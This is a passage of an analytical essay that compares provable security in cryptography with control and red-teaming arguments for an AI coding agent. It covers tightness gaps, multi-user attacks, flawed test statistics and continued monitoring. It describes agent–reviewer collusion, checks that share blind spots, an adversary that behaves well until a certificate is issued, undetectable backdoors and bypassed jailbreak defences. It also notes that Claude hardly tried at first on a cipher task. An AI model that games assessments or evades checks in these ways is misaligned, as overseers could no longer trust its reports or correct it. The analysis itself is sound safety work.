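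Deployed cryptography mostly rests on other assumptions, such as the hardness of factoring, of certain lattice problems, or of breaking a specific cipher. Factoring isn't exponentially hard, since mathematicians have known faster-than-exponential methods for decades. An attacker could write the search for a 128-bit AES key as a 3-SAT problem with thousands of variables, but a theorem about how running time grows with the number of variables doesn't guarantee that a problem of that particular size is hard.

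### When attackers improve quickly

Naor admitted that his grades for assumptions ignore past attempts to refute them, although the record of those attempts is a major reason for adopting an assumption. But that record shows only what past attackers could do. Anthropic writes that, within one year, language models went from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that human experts had missed for years.

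Saarinen gives an example involving McEliece, a long-established encryption method. In 2023 and 2024, a research institute in the United Arab Emirates offered prizes for recovering the secret keys of weakened versions. Each challenge was labelled by the work a simple exhaustive search would take, so a label of 83 meant about 2⁸³ steps, and that was the highest anyone solved before the deadline. In 2026, Saarinen solved five harder ones with a method that came from his experiments with AI. The one labelled 252 took about six minutes on a laptop. The method works only for particular parameters, and he does not claim it threatens the standard version of McEliece. Still, anyone who had taken the unclaimed prizes as evidence that those keys were strong would have been proved wrong within about two years.

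Suppose researchers have attacked a problem with the same effort every year for twenty years. The next year adds only 5% to the total, so the assumption will probably survive it. If their effort had doubled every year instead, the next year's effort would exceed the previous twenty years' combined, and the assumption's survival so far would be much weaker evidence that it will survive another year.

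How much a record of failed attacks shows also depends on how good the attempts were. When Anthropic's researchers first asked Claude to attack weakened versions of AES, it hardly tried, and reported that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". After they pressed it to look for new ideas, it found an attack on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far from practical. The earlier failures would therefore have been poor evidence that no better attack existed. Similarly, one of the AI workers studying HAWK dismissed the winning idea as infeasible before another worker made it work.

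An assumption also gains support when it survives a determined attack by the best current models. Wikström (2019), in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*, observes that a party that breaks one assumption can reduce trust in any other. He argues for more study of combiners, which join several schemes so that the result stays secure if at least one of them does. A developer can apply the same idea by preferring an argument that needs only one of two assumptions to be true over an argument that needs both.

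### The assumptions of a control argument

Agent security has no assumption comparable to the hardness of RSA. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a provable defence usually rests either on a hard mathematical problem or on a component that the attacker cannot tamper with. For AI agents, they write, "it is unclear what the security assumption could be". They mainly discuss outsiders who plant instructions in the material an agent reads, but control arguments have the same difficulty. These arguments typically rely on assumptions like the following, which the coding company might make.

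| Assumption | What would refute it | Who is trying | Does it restate the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks a certain ability | One demonstration of the ability | Outside evaluators, if the ability is a general one; otherwise only the company's testers | Yes, if the ability is getting damaging changes past the company's checks |
| The agent and the AI reviewer do not cooperate | One case in which the reviewer deliberately lets the agent's damaging change through | Probably nobody, unless the company arranges it | Partly, because it assumes that one of the two models is trustworthy |
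| The checker is sound, so it never passes a damaging change | One damaging change that it passes | The company's testers, and outsiders if they can get the checker | Almost entirely |
| The logs are complete | One action that another record shows and the log does not | Auditors, if another record exists | No |

If the company assumes that its agent cannot get a damaging change past the checks, it is making Alice's mistake. It could instead assume that the agent cannot carry out a plan of more than ten steps without writing them down, and argue separately that causing damage unnoticed would take more than ten steps. Outside researchers could try to disprove the ten-step assumption with puzzles unrelated to the company's software, as long as the model does its best on them. They would have a reason to try, because other developers might rely on the same assumption.

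The test would need many puzzles, for the reason Naor gives. If the agent can manage such a plan once in 1,000 attempts, a set of 100 puzzles has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, yet the agent could manage it about 100 times over 100,000 tasks.

Cryptographers also make assumptions about cooperation. As Naor notes, some protocols in which several parties compute a result together are secure without relying on a hard problem, as long as most of the parties are honest. Users can support that premise by choosing parties with conflicting interests, such as rival companies. The coding company can't do this if its reviewer is a copy of the agent, because it would be assuming that the same model has bad aims when it writes code and good aims when it reviews it. A reviewer from another developer makes the assumption more plausible, but the company would still need evidence about how the two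 models behave together.

The assumption about the checker is the hardest to defend. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if an AI component makes the right decision 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. They think building provable defences on such a component may be impossible, and recommend adding information from outside the model that does not depend on chance. The coding company's ordinary file permissions are already a safeguard of this kind. They limit what the agent can change, and anyone with access can test them.

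The company can also divide the assumption about the checker into smaller ones. It might assume that the checker examines every change, that it examines exactly the code the company releases, and that it recognises every type of flaw on a published list. A program can confirm the first two, and outsiders can try to refute the third. The company still has to assume that every damaging change contains a flaw on the list. That assumption is probably false, but the assessor can now see where the argument most needs evidence.

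The assumption that the logs are complete does not restate the conclusion, because a complete log prevents nothing unless somebody reads it and acts. If the assumption is false, that is easy to show with a second record the agent cannot alter, such as a network provider's list of connections. Without such a record, an auditor reading the log cannot notice a missing entry, and the assumption belongs in the last row of Naor's table.

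Assumptions about people also need to be testable. Naor wanted cryptographers to make falsifiable assumptions about what human users can do, and to base security proofs on those assumptions. A company could assume that a reviewer who sees at most ten changes a day catches at least 99% of each type of flaw on the list. This is falsifiable because the company could hide such flaws among ordinary work and count how many the reviewers catch. "Our reviewers are careful" is too vague to test this way.

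For each assumption, the assessor should ask when someone last tried to refute it, how hard they tried and which AI models they used. A failed attempt from January deserves less weight in December if much better models have appeared since. The company could also follow HAWK's designers and publish a small challenge version of its system, without customer data, and offer a prize for refuting a stated assumption about it. It would need to report how many people made a serious attempt, because an unclaimed prize is little evidence for the assumption if nobody tried to win it.

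## Calculating what the guarantee is worth in practice

Even if RSA is as hard to invert as cryptographers believe, hashed RSA signatures might be much easier to forge. Bellare and Rogaway's proof has a tightness gap, so it guarantees less security for the signatures than it assumes for RSA, and a user has to calculate how much security it guarantees.

### Counting the lost bits

Suppose an adversary can break a scheme in time T with probability ε, and the reduction uses it to solve the hard problem in time T′ with probability ε′. Koblitz and Menezes define the tightness gap as

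T′ε / (Tε′)

An attack that takes time T and succeeds with probability ε has to run about 1/ε times before it works, so breaking the scheme takes T/ε work in total. Similarly, if the reduction takes time T′ and succeeds with probability ε′, solving the hard problem through it takes T′/ε′ work. The gap is the ratio (T′/ε′)/(T/ε). In Bellare and Rogaway's proof, T′ is about the same as T and ε′ is ε/q, so the gap is about q, the number of messages that can be hashed during the attack.

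Cryptographers usually count work in bits. *Another Look at Tightness II* (Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues, 2016) defines a scheme as having k bits of security if T/ε is more than 2ᵏ for every attack. A gap of 2⁶⁰ takes 60 bits off the guarantee. If inverting RSA takes 2¹²⁸ steps and a forger can compute 2⁶⁰ hashes, the proof guarantees 128 − 60 = 68 bits for the signatures. A well-funded attacker can carry out 2⁶⁸ operations. An attack requiring that much work would not contradict the hardness of RSA, though the theorem does not show that one exists.

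In 2000, Coron, in *On the Exact Security of Full Domain Hash*, found a better reduction for the same scheme. Bellare and Rogaway's inverter hides its problem y in the hash of one message and hopes that the forger picks that message. Coron's inverter hides y in many messages:

1. For each message, the inverter picks a random number r. With probability p it answers the hash request with rᵉ, and otherwise with y × rᵉ.
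2. It can sign any message of the first kind, because r is the signature. It cannot sign a message of the second kind.
3. If the forger signs a message of the second kind, the signature s satisfies sᵉ = y × rᵉ, so s/r is the number the inverter wants.

The inverter needs every signature request to fall on the first kind of message and the forgery to fall on the second. This happens with probability p^(q_sig) × (1 − p), where q_sig is the number of signatures the forger requests. With the best choice of p, that is about 1/(2.7 × q_sig). If the signer issues at most 2³⁰ signatures, or about a billion, the gap falls to roughly 2³⁰ and the guarantee rises to 98 bits. (The factor of 2.7 costs another bit or so.)

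| Proof | Gap | Guarantee from a 128-bit problem | Hardness needed for a 128-bit guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellare and Rogaway | 2⁶⁰ | 68 bits | 188 bits |
| Coron | 2³⁰ | 98 bits | 158 bits |
| A proof with no gap | 1 | 128 bits | 128 bits |

Coron's bound is also easier to enforce, because the signer decides how many signatures to issue, whereas a forger computes hashes on its own machines, where nobody can count them.

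A signer can make up for a tightness gap by using longer keys, as the last column suggests, but longer keys make signing slower. Koblitz and Menezes report that standards bodies generally ignore these gaps when they recommend key sizes. This may do no harm, because a large gap can turn out in the same four ways as a flawed proof, from the best, a better proof such as Coron's, to the worst, a real attack.

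### Attacks on many users

Some gaps arise because a system has many users. Suppose each user has a random 128-bit key and all their encrypted messages start with the same standard header. An attacker who has intercepted the messages guesses a key, encrypts the header with it, and looks for the result in a sorted list of the intercepted messages. The guess succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸ if there is one user, and with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁸ if there are 2²⁰ users, or about a million. Finding the key of any one of n users is therefore n times faster than finding a particular user's key.

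Chatterjee and colleagues describe an attack of this kind, found by Greg Zaverucha, on an encryption method in an international standard. The method's proof is tight, but it covers only one user receiving one message. Sending 2¹² messages to each of 2²⁰ users reduces the security from 128 bits to 128 − 20 − 12 = 96 bits. The standard let programmers omit a random starting value that would have prevented the attack, because the single-user proof holds without it.

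FrodoKEM, a lattice-based method of sending secret keys, had the same weakness. Its designers had claimed that the parameters met their security targets "with a large margin". *Multi-ciphertext security degradation for lattices* (Bernstein, 2022) showed that 2⁸⁸ guesses would break one of 2⁴⁰ ciphertexts sent to a single FrodoKEM-640 key. *On the multi-target security of post-quantum key encapsulation mechanisms* explains that the general technique behind FrodoKEM loses only a few bits of security when the adversary has one target, but that attacks on FrodoKEM-640 and a similar scheme become feasible when the adversary has many. The designers replaced that version of FrodoKEM with one that adds fresh random data to each encryption, so each guess tests only one ciphertext.

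These attacks help only an adversary who will accept any victim. An adversary who wants to read a particular person's messages gains nothing from having a million other users to attack.

### MQDSS

The designers of MQDSS, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, knew their proof had a gap but ignored it when they chose the scheme's parameters. An MQDSS signature consists of 135 rounds, and in each round the signer answers two challenges. The first is one of 31 numbers and the second is one of two. A forger can fake a round by guessing either challenge in advance, so the chance of faking it is 1/31 + (30/31 × 1/2) = 16/31, or about 52%. The chance of faking all 135 rounds in one attempt is (16/31)¹³⁵, or about 2⁻¹²⁹, so the designers claimed 128 bits of security.

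Kales and Zaverucha (2019), in *Forgery Attacks on MQDSSv2.0*, found a way to forge signatures with about 2⁹⁵ hash computations. In a signature scheme, a hash function generates the challenges, so a forger can keep trying in private. Their attack divides the work into two phases:

1. The forger varies a random value in the signature until at least 41 of its 135 guesses at the first challenge are right. It can then answer either second challenge in those 41 rounds.
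2. It keeps this result and guesses the second challenge in the other 94 rounds, which takes about 2⁹⁴ attempts.

Neither phase takes much more than 2⁹⁴ attempts, and the forger's total is the sum of the two. The designers had multiplied the chances of success for all the rounds, which would be right only if a forger had to succeed in both phases at once.

Kales and Zaverucha tested the attack on a version with 40 rounds and forged signatures in 1 to 12 minutes on a desktop computer. They estimated that 184 rounds would restore the claimed security. The MQDSS team confirmed the attack the next day. It pointed out that the proof was still valid, but acknowledged that part of the gap it had "considered a proof-artifact" reflected a real attack. A later version of their paper, *An Attack on Some Signature Schemes Constructed from Five-Pass Identification Schemes* (Kales and Zaverucha, 2020),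 extended the method to other schemes with the same structure.

### A gap of 2⁵⁰⁴

Some theorems give no number and show only that an attack would lead to an "efficient" algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Such a statement can hide an enormous loss. Several authors concluded from one theorem of this type that the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, which produces random-looking bits, could safely output 9 bits per step with a 768-bit key. Koblitz and Menezes put these values into the best concrete bounds available and found that one bound guaranteed security only against adversaries with a negative running time, which means it guaranteed nothing.

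The most important case is lattice-based encryption, much of which depends on LWE, the problem of solving equations with small random errors. An attacker has to solve a randomly generated LWE problem, which might be easier than the hardest ones. Factoring, for example, is hard in general, but the product of two nearly equal primes is easy to factor because both lie close to its square root. The square root of 8,633 is about 92.9, and its factors are 89 and 97. If a scheme usually generated keys from such primes, attackers could break it.

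Oded Regev proved in 2005 that LWE has no such weakness if the lattices are large enough. His reduction turns any efficient method of solving random LWE problems into a quantum algorithm that finds fairly short vectors in every lattice, including the hardest ones. In *On Lattices, Learning with Errors* (2024), the latest version of his paper, Regev notes that if LWE turns out to be easy, the theorem will give researchers a new quantum algorithm for lattices.

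Chatterjee and colleagues went through Regev's proof and counted how many times the reduction has to run the LWE solver. The answer is about n^(11 + c + d₁ + 2d₂), where

- n is the dimension of the lattice,
- nᶜ is the number of equations the solver needs,
- 1/n^d₁ is the share of secrets for which it works, and
- 1/n^d₂ is its advantage over guessing.

They took n = 1,024, c = 1, and d₁ = d₂ = 12.8, which they considered reasonable for a system with 128-bit security. The exponent is then 50.4, and 1,024^50.4 is 2⁵⁰⁴. The fastest quantum algorithm known at the time for finding the shortest vector in a lattice of this size needed about 2²⁹³ steps. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at this size, because even if somebody could solve LWE in a single step, the reduction would produce a slower lattice algorithm than the one researchers already had.

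Gärtner (2023), in *Concrete Security from Worst-Case to Average-Case Lattice Reductions*, calculated that a system would need a dimension of about 35,800 for Regev's theorem to guarantee 128 bits of security, compared with about 1,000 in typical systems. Much of the loss comes from attacks that rarely succeed, because the reduction has to repeat such an attack many times to get a reliable solver. For an attack that takes time T and succeeds with probability ε, the running time of Gärtner's reduction grows with T/ε³. A 128-bit guarantee has to cover an attack that takes one step and succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, for which T/ε is 2¹²⁸ but T/ε³ is 2³⁸⁴. Even if the reduction's running time did not matter, the dimension would have to be about 9,400.

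The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) points out that ML-KEM, the lattice-based encryption method that NIST has standardised, uses dimensions of at most 1,024. Nobody has a reduction like Regev's that works for lattices that small.

### What a theorem without a useful number can offer

Chris Peikert, a lattice cryptographer, defended such theorems in *Soliloquy (2015)*, an online discussion that Bernstein had started. Soliloquy was an encryption scheme that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had secretly designed and later found a quantum attack against. Its random keys had a special structure that made them much weaker than other keys of the same general type. Experts outside GCHQ, including Peikert, had overlooked the importance of this structure for years. Soliloquy had no reduction from the hardest lattice problems. Peikert argued that such a reduction gives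 "a true lower bound on security" and prevents this kind of surprise. He added that he was considering only how the difficulty of attacks grows with the size of the problem, and that choosing parameters for a real system was a separate task.

A later discovery supports him. Regev's proof works only if the errors in the equations are above a certain size. In 2011, six years after the proof, Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge found a much faster attack on LWE that works when the errors are smaller, so the condition in the proof had marked a real boundary before anyone knew of the attack.

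Koblitz and Menezes object to Peikert's wording. People who build systems expect a "lower bound" to be a usable number, but this one would be useful only if the reduction were tight and the underlying lattice problem were known to be hard. Researchers have not seriously studied how hard it is to find vectors only as short as Regev's theorem requires. Gärtner also doubts the qualitative argument. He does not consider the theorem a strong reason to prefer current systems to lattice systems without such a theorem, though he does not think the gap shows that current systems are insecure.

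Both sides can be right, because a designer and a buyer need different things. Designers got good guidance from the theorem about the size of the errors. But a buyer who wants to know how much work it would take to break a 1,024-dimensional system has to rely on the best known attacks. An AI developer's argument can have the same limitation: it may be a good reason to prefer one way of supervising a coding agent over another without supporting any figure for the remaining risk.

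### From one task to a year

The coding company's argument also gets weaker because small risks per task add up. Suppose each task has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading the company to release a damaging change that nobody has reported. If the tasks are independent, the chance of this happening at least once in 100,000 tasks is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 63%.

To claim a 1% risk for the whole year, the company needs a failure rate of about 1 in 10 million per task. That rate is low enough even if the tasks aren't independent, because the chance of at least one failure is never greater than the sum of the chances for each task, and 100,000 × 1/10,000,000 is 1%.

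Whether tasks fail independently affects how failures are distributed. A plan that works for one copy of the agent will probably work for the others, so failures tend to occur together. In the extreme case, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that every task fails, and otherwise none does. The average is still one failure per year, as it is when tasks are independent, but the company would almost certainly see no failures until the year when every task failed.

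The number of customers matters too. If a developer sells the agent to 200 companies and each has an independent 1% risk of a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A customer concerned only with its own data can use the 1% figure, but the developer, its insurer and a regulator need the 87% figure because a failure at any of the companies concerns them.

### Three checks that each miss 1%

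Companies often combine several checks. Suppose an automated test, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer each miss at most 1% of any kind of damaging change. If their misses are independent, the probability that a change gets past all three is at most 0.01³, or one in a million. If all three tend to miss the same changes, the probability can be as high as 1%, in which case the second and third checks add nothing. Misses might coincide because the AI reviewer was trained on the human reviewers' past decisions, or because all three checks rely on the same incomplete description of what the software should do.

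The company can look for this dependence in its test results. Suppose it tries 10,000 damaging changes and the automated test misses 100 of them. If the checks are independent, the AI reviewer should miss about one of those 100. If the reviewer misses 40, the two checks together miss 0.4% of damaging changes instead of 0.01%.

Multiplying the rates also assumes that the adversary must pass every check in a single attempt. If it can keep partial progress, the work needed for each check adds up instead of multiplying, as in the forgery attack on MQDSS.

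An adversary gains much more if the 1% is only an average, as it was in the company's test of 500 changes. If all three checks always miss the same rare kind of change, they will still perform very well on accidental bugs, but an agent that knows this can get past them every time.

### Random errors and chosen errors

An average error rate ε measures how often a check fails on cases drawn from a particular source, such as last year's bugs. If future cases come from the same source, about a fraction ε of them will get through. But an adversary chooses its own cases, so its success depends on whether it can find a failure, which ε doesn't measure.

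Cryptographers can sometimes stop an adversary from gaining anything by choosing a hard input. The cr.yp.to blog gives an example from elliptic-curve cryptography, where a public key is sG, a fixed point G multiplied by a secret number s. Suppose a program can work out s for 99% of points, and an adversary picks one of the other 1%. The program's user can choose a random number r, add rG to the point, and submit the result, (s + r)G, instead. Whatever point the adversary picked, the submitted point is random, so the program finds s + r with 99% probability, and the user subtracts r to get s.

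Regev's theorem is similarly valuable because it connects random problems with the hardest ones. But nobody knows how to turn an arbitrary damaging change into a random one with the same flaw, so the coding company can't convert an average miss rate into a rate that holds for every change. It can only randomise its own decisions, such as which reviewer sees which change, and this doesn't help if all the reviewers have the same weakness.

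The distinction matters little when each error is cheap and reversible. Suppose the agent sometimes writes confusing error messages, and each costs $100 to find and fix. Even if the agent picked the worst moments on purpose, the company would lose only $5,000 if it noticed the pattern after 50 errors and then retrained or replaced the agent. In such cases, a limit on the average error rate, together with regular corrections, is enough to keep losses low. Safety arguments based on AI debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, provide this kind of limit.

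A single exposure of customers' data might cost $50 million, and the company could not reverse it. An agent could behave perfectly on 99,999 tasks and choose one other task on which to expose the data. Its error rate would be 1 in 100,000, which looks excellent, but customers could learn almost nothing about their risk from it.

### A worksheet

An assessor can enter the company's figures in a short worksheet twice, once with the company's assumptions and once with the least favourable assumptions consistent with the evidence. In this example, the developer has sold the agent to 200 companies. The unfavourable column uses the earlier case in which reviewers mistake most of the damaging changes for ordinary bugs, so the agent gets five attempts on average.

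| Entry | Question | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | How often does each check miss the kind of change it handles worst? | 1% | 1% |
| Opportunities | How many attempts does the agent get before the company stops it? | 1 | 5 |
| Copies | How many companies use the same agent? | 200 | 200 |
| Dependence between checks | How often do all three checks miss the same change? | 1 in a million | 1% |
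| Cost of one failure | How much damage does one failure do, and can anyone reverse it? | $50 million, irreversible | $50 million, irreversible |
| **Expected failures per year** | Opportunities × copies × chance that all three checks miss | 0.0002 | 10 |
| **Expected loss per year** | Expected failures × cost | $10,000 | $500 million |

The two totals differ by a factor of 50,000. The number of attempts accounts for a factor of 5 and the dependence between the checks for a factor of 10,000, so the assessor should ask for evidence about dependence first.

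The expected loss also doesn't show whether failures would happen separately or all at once. In the unfavourable column, each company has a 5% chance of a failure. If the 200 companies' risks are independent, the developer can expect about ten separate failures. If the copies succeed or fail together, there is a 95% chance that nothing happens and a 5% chance that all 200 companies lose their customers' data, at a cost of $10 billion, which might bankrupt a developer that could survive ten failures.

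## Using tests and red teams to stand in for the worst case

Most of the figures in the coding company's worksheet would come from tests, which measure how much harm a red team managed to cause. No test directly measures how much harm the best possible adversary could cause.

In the company's test of 500 damaging changes, the checks missed half of the changes of one kind, so the worst-case miss rate is at least about 50%. It could be 90% if another kind, which nobody tried, is harder to catch. The test gives a lower limit on the worst case, but the safety argument needs an upper limit. If the checks had caught every change, the test would have shown only that the worst-case miss rate is at least zero, which is true of every system.

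Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, points out that researchers often set even the lower limit on an adversary's success rate too low, because they report only the success rate of the best single attack. Suppose ten testers each use a different method, and each method works on a different tenth of the tasks. No tester succeeds on more than 10% of tasks, but an adversary that picks the right method for each task succeeds on all of them. Goodfellow recommends counting a task as a failure if any of the methods works on it.

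*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls robustness "a negative goal" because a defender has to show that no attack works. It also explains why red teams are useful. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but someone looking for it may find it. If a strong red team finds nothing, that is therefore good evidence that accidents will be rare, but weaker evidence that the system will withstand an adversary that searches better than the red team did.

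### What happened to image classifiers

For over a decade, researchers have run such tests on image classifiers, which are AI systems that name what a picture shows. Altering a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel it. Many researchers have published defences, along with tests in which the known attacks failed.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. They adapted their attacks to each defence, which researchers call adaptive evaluation, and circumvented six completely and one partially without altering the pictures more than each defence allowed. Most attacks on a classifier follow its gradient, a calculation that shows which changes to the pixels will change the answer fastest. Those seven defences had made the gradient useless,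 so the usual attacks failed even though the classifier still mislabelled slightly altered pictures. The attacks did not circumvent the other two defences, which trained classifiers on attacked pictures, but those classifiers labelled only 47% and 15% of attacked pictures correctly.

Adaptive evaluation was standard practice by 2020, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen more published defences whose designers had attempted it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) bypassed twelve defences for language models, with attack success rates above 90% for most of them, although most of the papers introducing these defences had reported rates near zero.

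The designers had full access to their own defences but still missed these attacks, probably because they tested each defence against the attacks they had in mind when they built it. Carlini and colleagues advise designers to change their mindset completely and try as hard as possible to show that their defence fails. The coding company could instead give this job to people who did not design its checks and who earn a bonus for defeating them.

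Some test results show that the attack was weak. Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker who may alter a picture without limit should always succeed, and that an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one with less. If the results break either rule, the attack is performing badly for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defence. The coding company can make a similar comparison by switching off all its checks in a test copy of its system. If its testers still fail in 20% of their attempts to get a damaging change into a release, they are making mistakes that a better adversary might avoid.

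Randomness can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked defences meant to stop language models from answering harmful requests. Defences that always treat the same request the same way failed on nearly every prompt. Three that alter the request at random seemed to work on 62% to 88% of prompts. Chen and colleagues do not trust these success rates, because the attacker could add enough text to make a harmful request look harmless. They think the random alterations made successful attacks harder to find without removing the weaknesses. They could prove much less than the test suggested. For one safety detector with random alterations, their guarantee covered an average of about two changed tokens (short pieces of text).

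### Better testers, more access and a margin

A company can bring its test closer to the worst case by using testers who are more capable than its agent, but it needs evidence of how capable they are. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a positive control: running the same test on a system already known to be unsafe.

A red team that breaks nearly every system it tests may provide little evidence that a system is acceptable when it fails to break it. Suppose testers break through in 90% of campaigns against unsafe systems and 10% of campaigns against acceptable ones. A campaign is then nine times as likely to find nothing against an acceptable system as against an unsafe one (90% versus 10%). If the testers instead broke through in 85% of campaigns against acceptable systems, a campaign would be only 1.5 times as likely to find nothing (15% versus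 10%).

A good red-team campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of routine tests. Kaur calculates that matching the ninefold ratio would take a fixed list of about 4,400 prompts if an unsafe system fails on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one fails half as often. But a hundred attempts by an expert who learns from each one count as a single campaign, because they are not independent. Kaur also reports that almost no laboratory publishes its success rate on a positive control.

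If the coding company plants a known weakness in a copy of its checks as a positive control and the testers find it, they have shown only that they can find the kind of weakness someone thought to plant, and the agent might exploit another kind.

Giving testers more access helps because a test covers adversaries who know less than the testers, but not those who know more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a red team's results can also depend heavily on its members, instructions, tools and number of rounds, so finding no risks does not imply that the risks are low.

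Carlini and colleagues would let a defender keep a few secrets from the adversary, as long as the defender can easily replace them and nobody can work them out by using the system. The coding company's random choice of reviewer qualifies because the company makes a new choice for each change. The reviewers' checklist does not qualify, because each rejection reveals something about it.

A company can also add a safety margin by testing its safeguards under harder conditions than they will face in use. It might switch off one of its three checks during the test, or give the testers ten times as long as the agent will have. The result is an upper limit on the agent's success rate only if the margin is larger than the agent's advantage over the testers, so the company has to justify the size of the margin. Suppose three successive AI models, each playing the adversary, succeed 0.1%, 0.3% and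 1% of the time. If the trend continues, a threefold margin would cover about one more generation of models. But even a fivefold margin would not have covered past cases in which a better attack raised success rates from near zero to 90%.

### How many clean trials are enough

A test with no failures can put an upper limit on how often a system fails, but only under the conditions of the test. If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor who sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which this chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a system has no failures on a popular safety benchmark of 520 prompts, the limit is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

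| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 400 tasks per working day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 7 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 75 days |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 30 years |
| 1 in 10 million | About 30 million | 300 years |

The last row is the per-task rate the coding company needs to keep the risk for the whole year at 1%. The company could run many copies of the agent at once to save time, but its human reviewers are part of the system under test, and they can't review 30 million changes.

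Small tests are still useful for common failures. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a system fails at some rate with the hypothesis that it fails half as often. If the higher rate is 1%, 520 prompts without a failure favour the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the higher rate is 1 in 10,000, the factor is about 1.03, so the same result provides almost no evidence for either hypothesis.

The rule of three also assumes independent trials. Testers often write prompts from templates, and prompts from one template tend to succeed or fail together. If 520 prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, which leaves the equivalent of about 153 independent trials. This raises the limit from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

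Developers also have to say what they counted as a trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers collected five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card did not report how many of these were harmful. Readers therefore can't estimate the share of harmful answers, which matters more to users than the share of prompts that produced one.

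Even with independent trials, the calculation applies to real use only if the system behaves there as it did in the test. If a system always fails on a type of task that is very rare in the test but very common in use, it might pass the test without a single failure, and that result would set no useful limit on failures in use. For accidental failures, a company can make the test match real use more closely by testing on a random sample of its real tasks. This doesn't work for an adversary that can recognise a test, because it can behave well until the test is over.

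### An adversary that waits for the certificate

Some cars have contained software that kept emissions low during official tests and let them rise on the road. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates how much harm an AI system could do with the same strategy. An assessor watches the system for as long as necessary and then either issues a certificate or refuses it. The certificate is irrevocable, and nobody acts on what happens afterwards. The result uses four quantities:

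- H is the number of tasks that the certificate permits.
- v is the probability of a failure on each task when the adversary is active.
- p is the lower probability of a failure when no adversary interferes.
- γ is the highest acceptable probability of refusing a certificate to a system without an active adversary.

Singh proves that, for any such assessment, some adversary can cause an expected number of extra failures of at least

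H(v − p)(1 − γ)

The proof has three steps:

1. During the assessment, the adversary does nothing. Everything the assessor sees is exactly as likely as it would be without an adversary.
2. The assessor therefore issues a certificate just as often as for an unattacked system, which is with probability at least 1 − γ.
3. The adversary then becomes active, and each of the H tasks adds v − p expected failures.

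In Singh's numerical illustration, p is 0.225, v is 0.9 and H is 40. If γ is 0.05, the adversary causes at least 40 × 0.675 × 0.95 = 25.65 extra failures on average. The only ways to lower this figure are to refuse more harmless systems, permit fewer tasks, limit what an active adversary can do, or keep monitoring after issuing the certificate. The assessor cannot lower it by testing for longer, adapting the test or making secret random choices.

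Singh also tested the effect in a simulated banking system. All 48 assessments ended in a certificate, and Singh then continued each one both with and without an active adversary. The continuations with the adversary had 96 security violations in 192 tasks, while those without it had none in 191 completed tasks. The theorem requires the adversary to know when the assessment has ended, but in another experiment a language model with an adversarial objective could often infer this from unreliable hints.

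Stricter tests also require more trials. In one of Singh's robot simulations, the normal failure rate was 45%. An assessor who wanted to rule out a rate of 46% would need about 22,942 trials on average, but only 40 were allowed. This assumes that the assessor certifies a system with a 45% failure rate at least 95% of the time, and one with a 46% failure rate at most 0.625% of the time. Doubling the difference to two percentage points cuts the number of trials to about 5,747, because the number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Even an assessor who ran all these trials would learn only how the system behaves during the assessment.

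Continued monitoring removes one of the theorem's premises. Singh designed a monitor that compares the observed failures with many possible elevated failure rates and permanently stops the system when the evidence of an elevated rate is strong enough. Over a long deployment, the extra failures above a chosen reference rate grow roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, rather than in proportion to it. A monitor that looks for only one elevated rate does worse, because an adversary can fail at a lower rate. For 100 tasks in one simulated setting, Singh calculated a worst case of about 14 extra failures with the broader monitor and 35 with the narrower one.

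In live trials, the broader monitor reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, even though the adversary knew its rules and could see its current reading. It never raised an alarm in 48 runs without an active adversary. But it also cut the average number of completed tasks from 24 to 12.21. At the original rate of one violation every two tasks, stopping early would account for about six of the eight violations avoided.

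The coding company already promises to end the deployment when anyone identifies a damaging change. If it keeps that promise, Singh's theorem does not apply. The theorem would apply if the company used its one-month test to justify a year of use and ignored later evidence. Monitoring also has to detect failures before they do irreversible damage, such as exposing customers' data.

Examining the model itself may not reveal a waiting adversary. Researchers have shown that, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds, some specially structured networks can contain behaviour that no feasible inspection would detect. AISI includes this result in its research agenda.

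### Proofs over every input

Unlike a test, a proof can supply the upper limit, because it covers every input in a stated range. Researchers have developed such proofs, called certificates of robustness, mainly for image classifiers.

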